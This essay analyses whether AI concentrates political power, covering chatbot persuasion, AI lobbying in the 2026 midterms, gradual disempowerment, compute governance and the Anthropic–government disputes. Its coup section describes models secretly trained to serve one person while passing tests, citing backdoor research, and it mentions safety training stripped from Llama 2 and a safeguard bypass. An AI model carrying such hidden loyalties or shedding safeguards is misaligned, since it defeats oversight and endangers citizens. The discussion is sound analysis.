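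This is mostly a forecast. Both co-authors accept that competition reduces the danger, and von Thun says the market is still competitive and many of the harms are only beginning to emerge. Early evidence on shopping is mixed. AI Central's *The New Middlemen* reports that OpenAI scaled back purchases inside ChatGPT in March 2026 because people compared products there but rarely bought them. That makes commissions harder to collect, but ChatGPT can still influence what people buy, since a customer who pays on the shop's own website may be buying whatever ChatGPT listed first.

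Established companies are also blocking agents. The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse and Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights. Meta has instead made deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. For now, the company that owns an agent is only one of several that control what it can buy. But an agent that can buy only from its maker's partners already narrows its user's choices, even if its model is unbiased.

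News bears more directly on the concern about democracy. ChatGPT Pulse, for example, writes a personal briefing from what it has on a user's interests, calendar and email. CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* reports that more than 75% of news executives in a Reuters Institute survey expected such tools to have a large or very large effect on publishers. Omissions from a personal briefing are harder to notice and challenge than omissions from a newspaper's front page, because only one person sees the briefing and she may not know about the missing story.

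Agents could also work against the platforms. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, suggests that truly independent agents could find better deals and check facts on a large scale. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicted that the first successful agents would belong to platform companies and act on their behalf. The companies that released agents in 2026 fit the first part of that prediction, but researchers still have to measure whether the agents favour their makers over their users.

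### From an experiment to an electorate

The persuader had unusually good conditions in these experiments. In the 2026 study, the typical participant was paid and spent 14 minutes on one political question. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and keep their basic fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so boredom wasn't much of an obstacle once they had started. However, they had all volunteered for a study, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet gives the operator hardly any opportunity to discuss immigration.

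Participants also heard only one side. In a real campaign, both parties can use AI, and some of the effects should cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could still tilt the contest, even if everyone had equal access, by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Users could then switch to a rival's model. How much this helps depends on whether rival models differ, and the 18 models that all favoured Biden suggest that having many companies doesn't guarantee a range of political views.

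Fear of losing customers should discourage operators from steering users, but xAI seems to have suffered little after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Six days later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. A brand with a broader audience than Grok's would probably suffer more. Even so, customers can leave only over a bias they know about.

The best reason for calm is that the effects fade, so a single conversation early in a campaign would have little influence left by election day. But people talk to assistants every week, and no long-term experiment has established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop responding to them. Finding out matters more than producing another estimate of one conversation's effect.

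A very small effect could still decide a close election. Suppose 100 million people vote and half of them use the same assistant. If a slant in its answers moves one user in 200 from one candidate to the other, 250,000 people switch and the gap between the candidates changes by 500,000 votes, or half a percentage point. For comparison, Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by about 0.6 points. Nobody knows whether one in 200 is realistic, because a shift of a few points on an opinion scale often doesn't change a vote. People who did switch would probably credit their own judgement.

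Researchers have a better chance of spotting such a slant than voters do. Imagine that they ask a model many balanced pairs of questions and count how often its answers favour one candidate. A fair model would score 50%, and a slightly tilted one 51%. Telling the two apart takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 19,600 answers,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real tilt. With 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $10 per million tokens, the whole test would cost about $200.

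Testers can get enough data to detect a small bias, but it is hard to agree on what a fair score would be. If one candidate has said more false things, an accurate model will correct that candidate more often. The testers also have to get the same answers as ordinary users, which the operator could prevent.

### Steering or accident?

Models from different companies can share a slant without anyone planning it. Developers train on much of the same web text, and the graders who rate their models' answers may have similar ideas of a good answer. This uniformity could be bad for public debate, but it is steering only if someone caused it on purpose.

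A sudden change in one company's model is more suspicious than a slant that all models share. Researchers who test several models regularly can subtract the general trend:

excess change = (change in the company's model) − (average change in rival models).

If the share of a model's answers that favour a candidate rises from 50% to 58% in a month, while the share for its rivals rises from 50% to 51%, the model has moved 7 points more than they have. Something at that company probably caused the difference, though it could be an innocent update to the search software. The case for deliberate steering is stronger if the change serves the owner's interests. A good test would be to ask every model about a proposed law that would hurt only one of the companies, and see whether that company's model answers differently from the others.

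An answer that matches the owner's opinion doesn't prove that the owner asked for it. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 to choose a side between Israel and Palestine in one word. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no standing instruction to do this. xAI later explained that Grok, when asked for its opinion, had looked up what the company or Musk might have said so that it could match their views. The company then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. If xAI's account is right, users were getting answers fitted to the owner's views even though nobody had planned it.

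Proof of intent would have to come from the company's internal records, such as the graders' guidelines, old versions of the standing instructions, or messages about why someone changed them. A court or an auditor with the right powers could demand these. The other useful clue for outsiders is how the company responds when they report a slant, because a company that knowingly left one in place would be choosing to keep it, however it began. xAI changed Grok's instructions within days of learning about the searches for Musk's posts.

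## Could control of AI labour and wealth weaken democratic institutions?

Whoever controls AI could weaken democracy without changing anybody's opinions. The owners of AI companies could spend their fortunes on politics, governments could stop needing their citizens' work and taxes, or a small group could use AI systems to seize a state. Only the political spending has begun, and in the US midterm elections of November 2026 it achieved much less than the donors hoped. The other two dangers are still forecasts. Governments would stop needing their citizens only if AI replaced most workers, and a takeover would depend on AI replacing the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order.

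| Route | Steps | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Money | AI makes its owners extremely rich; they spend heavily on politics; the spending changes who wins or what lawmakers do; new laws protect the fortunes | Turning money into election results and laws |
| Lost bargaining power | AI does most paid work; governments live on taxes from AI companies; they neglect people they no longer need; voters can't force them to change | Why people without economic weight would also lose the power of their votes |
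| Seizure of power | AI replaces soldiers and officials; a small group controls these systems; it takes over the state; nobody can reverse this | Getting unchecked control of enough armed systems |

### The railroad comparison

American railroads are the usual example of a huge investment that turned into political power. In Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman compares them with AI data centres. The United States spent 2.24% of its GDP a year on railroads between 1870 and 1890. The Columbia University economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that spending on data centres will be 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total.

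AI would be the bigger project in a typical year but not in total, because the railroad boom lasted much longer. Twenty years of railroad spending at 2.24% of GDP add up to about 45% of one year's GDP, while eight years of AI spending at 3.63% would add up to about 29%.

Van Nieuwerburgh extrapolates from projects that companies have planned or started, and assumes they will finish only about 55%. Earlier in 2026 he expected an average of about 2.8% of GDP, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*, so his estimate is still changing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of GDP. AI investment is therefore already about as large a share of GDP as railroad investment was, but Van Nieuwerburgh's larger figure is a forecast.

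Railroad owners decided where the tracks and stations went, which made some land valuable and other land worthless. They also formed alliances, called trusts, that kept prices high, and they often bribed politicians to leave them alone. In 1872, newspapers revealed that insiders at the Union Pacific railroad had sold shares cheaply to members of Congress. Congress created a railroad regulator in 1887, and reforms such as the secret ballot gave voters more power, but these changes took decades.

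Comparable AI fortunes would need enormous revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI revenue would have to reach $3.5 trillion, or 8.8% of American GDP, in 2032 to justify the spending. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives his figure as $3.7 trillion, and reports that revenue would have to grow by about 80% a year from the roughly $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The research firm Capital Economics thinks even $2 trillion by the early 2030s is very unlikely, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

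Zuckerman argues that AI can earn so much only by taking over much of what companies now spend on labour. If he is right, the largest AI fortunes will exist only if AI has also replaced many workers. Citizens would then face richer donors while losing some of their economic power.

### What AI money has bought so far

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, according to Schwellenbach's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), written for the Project On Government Oversight. That was 61% more than a year earlier. The total is approximate, because the companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax code definition of lobbying, while the other two used the definition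 in the lobbying law.

Older technology companies still lobby on a larger scale. Meta spent the most of them that quarter, according to Semafor's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Dozens of defence start-ups that focus on AI also spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, over 60% more than a year before, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*.

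These sums are tiny by the industry's standards. Anthropic reported $2.11 million of lobbying in a quarter when it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, roughly $4,700 for every dollar of lobbying. It could spend ten times as much on lobbying with little effect on its finances. Current spending is therefore a poor guide to how much influence the industry could try to buy if it felt threatened.

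Election spending was larger, but AI donors backed opposing sides. Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation, has donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules, and its donors include Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

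Some donors gave far more as individuals. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, and Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Most of this money went to Republicans, who lost control of Congress.

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked only at competitive races and counted crypto and AI groups together. These groups had lost nine of the twelve races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on the ones they won.

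White's count is better evidence about crypto money than about AI money. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep one Democrat, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, which probably accounts for most of the losing total. AI groups mostly avoided such contests. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

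The AI groups fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Bores lost, but Brockman then withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected.

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million and lost most of his biggest races, but this doesn't prove that political money is harmless. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters in 2026 were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertising. Musk might have done much better in another year.

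Money may also be more effective at blocking laws than at electing candidates. In California, opponents, including the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, outspent supporters of a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth 250 to 1, and on election night the measure appeared to be failing, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. In Washington, a bill needs both houses of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so an AI company that wants to avoid regulation needs to stop a bill at only one of these stages.

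A large campaign fund can also influence lawmakers without being spent. If a lawmaker drops an AI bill because she fears a costly primary, the spending records won't show it. On the other hand, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and lawmakers fear voters too. Even candidates who benefited from the money didn't always follow the donors' wishes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The new Congress's votes on AI bills will be better evidence of the money's influence than the election results.

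In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author worry that voters' anger about data centres hides the larger issue of AI companies' political and financial influence. A company could settle many of the local complaints by paying for its own electricity and water, and still lobby as much as before.

### If governments no longer need their citizens

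Governments look after their citizens partly out of self-interest. As 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out, healthy, contented people work more, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much of this incentive. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, considers AI-driven concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, though it is very unsure how large the problem is.

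Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and states serve people partly because people run them, so each job that passes to AI slightly reduces the pressure to serve people. This could happen without anyone planning it or any single breakthrough causing it. A ministry could sensibly automate its tax office, and a company its accounts, while citizens as a group lose their influence.

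*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this future with life in an oil state. A ruler who lives on oil money can neglect schools and needn't bargain with taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have a similar effect, because investing in machines would pay better than investing in people.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. But countries with and without oil differ in many ways that such a comparison can miss. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in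 2014 that the damage began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and started to collect most of the profits themselves.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger to democracy depends heavily on whether governments or companies collect the money from AI. A government that taxed AI companies heavily would resemble an oil state after the 1970s, with plenty of revenue that didn't depend on its citizens' work. If it failed to tax them, it would need its remaining taxpayers more, but the companies would keep the wealth, and the danger would again come from private money.

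Oil wealth also seems more likely to keep dictators in power than to destroy democracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has old democratic institutions too, so the record of oil states is only weak evidence about its future. However, oil only provides money to pay soldiers and officials, while AI might provide that money and also do their jobs.

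Pensioners' political influence is a good reason to doubt that people without jobs would lose their power. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies are usually afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Citizens whose jobs were taken by AI could use their votes in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live among workers who can strike and officials who can refuse to rig an election. If hardly anyone had such leverage, free elections might depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI. Still, those who argue that concentrated AI compute threatens democracy have to explain how hundreds of millions of voters would let their votes become worthless, which is harder than explaining why companies would automate jobs.

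Even a spectacular success for AI would leave a lot of human work in 2032. If $3.5 trillion is 8.8% of GDP, then GDP would be about $40 trillion. Employees' pay is roughly half of American GDP, which would make it about $20 trillion. If every dollar of AI revenue replaced a dollar of pay,

3.5 / 20 ≈ 18%

of pay would disappear. Companies mostly replace people when the machine is cheaper, so the loss could be larger, about 35% if AI cost half as much as the workers. That would be a terrible shock, but workers would still earn and pay tax on most of what they do now. And this is the result of a forecast that Capital Economics finds very hard to believe.

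Longer forecasts are even less certain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions are similar. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. A financial crash or a long technical plateau would give governments time to change their tax systems and welfare states.

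Citizens also have some leverage that doesn't depend on their jobs. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and 43 American cities voted in 2026 to restrict them. CBS News reports that economists expect the Democrats' victories to slow construction and make it more expensive. A company can look for a friendlier town, but it still needs permission to build there.

### How compute limits the number of AI workers

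An AI workforce consists of copies of a model, and every copy needs chips to run on. Someone who controls a tenth of the world's running compute can therefore run far more AI workers than someone who rents a few servers, even if both have the same model.

Suppose that an AI system could do office work as well as a person, that one H100 could run five such systems at once, and that the owner used half of its chips for them. The systems could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so each would do the work of about 4.4 people. The number of workers is then

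H100-equivalents × 0.5 × 5 × 4.4 = H100-equivalents × 11.

| Who controls the chips | H100-equivalents | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with 10% of the compute running at the end of 2025 | 1,600,000 | 17.6 million |
| A developer with 1% | 160,000 | 1.8 million |
| A customer renting 1,000 B200s | 2,300 | 25,000 |
| A university group with eight H100s | 8 | 88 |

For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that Amazon needs 1.5 million people and that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak. The figure of five workers per chip is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But an error there would change every row by the same factor, so the largest developer in the table would still have about 700 times as many AI workers as the customer with 1,000 B200s.

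Even if everyone could hire the same AI lawyer, one company could hire millions of them. This is a serious problem for the idea that cheap access to models will keep power evenly spread. Cheap access would still help a great deal where a few good AI workers are enough, for example to check a government's budget or challenge a permit.

Competition between developers is better protection, at least for now, since none of them used much more than a tenth of the running compute at the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours worries that this balance could collapse if one developer automated AI research first. Its systems might find ways to run more or better AI workers on the same chips, and its share of compute would then understate its lead. Compute could also overstate a developer's power, because AI systems can plan and write, but the developer would still need people, robots or armed drones to occupy a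 building.

### Could a small group seize power?

Anyone who attempts a coup needs many people to obey, and some of them may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, said the vote had succeeded because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

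In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a protection against coups by replacing the people who might refuse to take part. In the simplest case, a leader has military AI systems built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A drone that followed every order from the president would also follow an order to attack parliament.

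Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might eventually install one of them in an army or a ministry. There is some experimental support for one part of this plan. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But the trigger was simple, and it would be much harder to train in a loyalty to one person that held across years of unfamiliar situations.

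Davidson and his co-authors also warn that a few people inside a company or government could have exclusive access to the best models while everyone else relied on weaker ones. These insiders could use their advantage to plan a takeover or break into military computers. Developers already hold some capabilities back, but a short delay before a wider release gives insiders much less of an advantage than a permanent monopoly would.

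Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, which is the best reason for optimism. They are mostly rich, their officers accept civilian rule, and a plotter can expect very few people to obey him. Wealth and officers' acceptance of civilian rule would still protect a democracy with an automated army, but the plotter's lack of followers might not. The historical record is therefore reassuring about the near future, but less so about a state that had replaced most of its soldiers.

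A plotter would still have to control enough armed systems that no one else could stop the plot, which is the least likely step in the plan. Armies tend to be cautious about weapons they can't fully control, and they could buy from several competing developers so that no single hidden loyalty reached all their systems. Rival companies could also test each other's models. 80,000 Hours replies that fear of a foreign enemy might lead an army to skip such precautions, and that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country when the rest of its forces did not intervene.

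A plotter who took the capital would also have to govern the rest of the country. In the United States, he would face fifty state governments, thousands of police forces and courts across the country, most of which would still employ people. He would have to wait until they had automated their work too, or win over enough of their staff, even though AI was supposed to remove his need for human cooperation.

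## Does concentrated compute empower companies or governments?

Companies own most AI compute, but most of the large owners and leading developers are American and must obey US law. Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for all users worldwide in response to a letter the US Commerce Department sent on 12 June 2026. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had begun removing Anthropic's models from its systems because the company refused to lift two limits on their use.

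A chokepoint gives power to whoever can command it, whether or not they own it. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that a state can exploit the hubs of a global network by cutting others off or by watching what passes through. They were writing about financial messaging and the internet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to AI, where a few firms in one or two countries control access to the technology. The US government could reach most of frontier AI with perhaps a dozen orders, whereas it would need ten thousand orders and a lot of foreign help if the world's AI chips were held by ten thousand owners in a hundred countries.

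### The case for regulating AI through chips

Concentrated compute makes it much easier for an elected government to regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data, algorithms and finished weights at almost no cost. A cluster of thousands of chips uses enough electricity for inspectors to find it, count the chips and estimate what it could train. A government can also stop a shipment of chips, and it has few manufacturers to supervise.

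Officials could use these properties to subsidise computing for work they consider beneficial, make cloud companies report very large training runs, or require several parties to approve the riskiest runs before they start. The 19 authors, several of whom then worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which of these ideas were desirable.

Rules of this kind can leave almost everybody alone. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 achieves 30% of its rated 990 trillion operations a second, a run of that size takes

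10²⁶ / (990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 94 million chip-hours.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report very large training runs. A run at the reporting threshold would cost about $260 million at October 2026's price of $2.74 an hour per H100, and 100,000 H100s would need 39 days to finish it. A school or small business would not reach that threshold by accident. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

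Compute rules are much less effective for small models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, under a thousandth of the threshold. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, and a register of large data centres would not have revealed this. Because algorithms keep improving, developers can train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed threshold.

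Sastry and colleagues also warn that giving a central authority more control over compute "carries serious risks". Hackers could hijack a remote off switch built into chips, large companies could capture the regulator, and a government could use its control to suppress dissent. In early 2024 they thought control over computation was still fairly widely distributed, and saw little sign that its owners were using it for political ends. A badly designed regulator could therefore centralise power more than the market had. They recommend that governments confine controls to industrial-scale AI, review the thresholds at least once a year, and write limits on officials' powers into law where possible. They would use advance controls only for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

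The paper describes policymakers as "ideally legitimate" authorities. The democratic case for compute regulation depends on them actually being legitimate, because a complete list of large data centres and their customers would be just as useful to a government that wanted to silence its critics.

### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

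The reported reason was cybersecurity. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, says that an American company it doesn't name told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which could have let users have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other AI models. If the press accounts are right, one company's complaint led to a government order against another. The complaint may have been sincere, but companies that see it succeed could use similar complaints against their competitors.

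Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Officials had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. In this one, Commerce cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

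Mayer Brown considers the order legally novel. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. The order also relied on a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, which is an odd basis for cutting off users in Canada. A customer with employees there soon sued to have the order cancelled.

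The government held no public process. Just Security noted in June that officials had published neither the order nor their reasons, so other developers could not tell whether their models might be next. The letter of June 2026 came with no published criteria and, at first, no exception for allies. By contrast, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a public threshold for controlling the weights of closed models, again 10²⁶ operations, and gave 18 close allies preferential access. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

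Companies in allied countries had to stop work in the middle of tasks, and most had no claim under their contracts. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter guardrails, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Meanwhile, another developer had agreed to the government's request to release its newest models first to a small group of partners, and had told officials about their participation. That arrangement gives the government some of the power to watch that Farrell and Newman described, as well as the power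 to cut people off.

Commerce did all this without taking any action on chips. It could reach every user because one American company controlled access to the models. Concentrated compute contributed indirectly, since so few companies can afford to train such models, but the models being closed mattered at least as much as the hardware. The tighter guardrails are also relevant to the worry about steering. If they were a condition of restoring access, as seems likely, an unpublished order changed how a model behaved for users around the world. That change concerned hacking, but a government could apply the same pressure to a model's political answers, and users would again be unable to read the order.

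### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon started using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept, and the company refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude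 Supply Label* (2026).

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His department ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. This went much further than ending a contract. Anthropic told the court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also pointed out that the department was calling Claude a danger while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges.

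Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in late March and set it aside on 27 August. The law behind that designation covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that a company openly enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the ban, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September it upheld the ban by two votes to one.

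This second law covers the risk that any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains restrictions into it, and that its motive is irrelevant. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But an army has good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse to work during a battle, and the Pentagon had some evidence that Claude might. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

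But the majority's reading of the law is worryingly broad. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike. National Law Review adds that a software company could count as a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The courts also differed on whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, and noted that it had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

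On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

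### Who was the check on whom?

Anthropic was trying to limit how an elected government used AI, while the government was trying to stop a private supplier from restricting its armed forces. Both could claim to be defending democracy. People who fear mass surveillance may be glad that a company refused to help with it. But nobody elected Anthropic, and another company's limits might protect only its owner's investments.

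Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, including xAI. A corporate refusal prevents a use of AI only if every capable supplier refuses. Suppose each supplier independently has a 50% chance of refusing an abusive request. A single supplier would block the request half the time, but five suppliers would all refuse only about 3% of the time. Concentration therefore makes a company's refusal more likely to stop a government, whether that government is good or bad. The calculation leaves out that a government can pressure one supplier more easily than five.

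Anthropic ultimately kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon's ban remained in place. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A large developer can evidently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, though a small contractor might well have given in.

In June the government was acting as a regulator, and Anthropic was far less able to refuse. An order to stop exporting applies to a company's whole business, and defying it can be a crime. Just Security reports speculation that the order was further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Nobody has published evidence of this, and the two models' hacking abilities could plausibly explain the order on their own. The government's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right, which is a serious problem even if officials had good intentions.

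### Countries without a frontier developer

Even if American compute were well regulated, only American voters would have a say in it. People in France or Kenya can't vote out the officials who decide whether they may use Claude.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the two countries "control" this share, but the figure is based on where large GPU clusters are, not who owns the chips. The table lists it with a second figure on location, from the Carnegie Endowment, and one on operators, from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency.

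| What is counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Where large GPU clusters are | 90% in the United States and China | CNAS |
| Where advanced AI clusters are, May 2025 | Almost three-quarters in the United States | Carnegie Endowment |
| Who operates the data centres that other organisations use for AI | Over 90% American or Chinese companies | ITU |
| Who owns the chips, end of 2025 | 71% five American companies, just over 5% Chinese companies | Epoch AI |

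The difference between owning a data centre and hosting it matters in a dispute. If Microsoft owns a data centre in Sweden, the Swedish government can regulate the building and its power supply, but the US government can still give orders to Microsoft. A country that hosts foreign-owned chips therefore has less control over them than a map of data centres suggests.

Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI" projects, which use public money to build domestic computing, models or data. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union were backing at least one, up from 16 governments in 2023, according to CNAS (2026). But of the infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS index, about 63% disclose a foreign partner, and around half rely on an American company. Nvidia alone supplies GPUs to 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government with its own data centre no longer depends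 on an American cloud company, but it usually still depends on an American chip designer.

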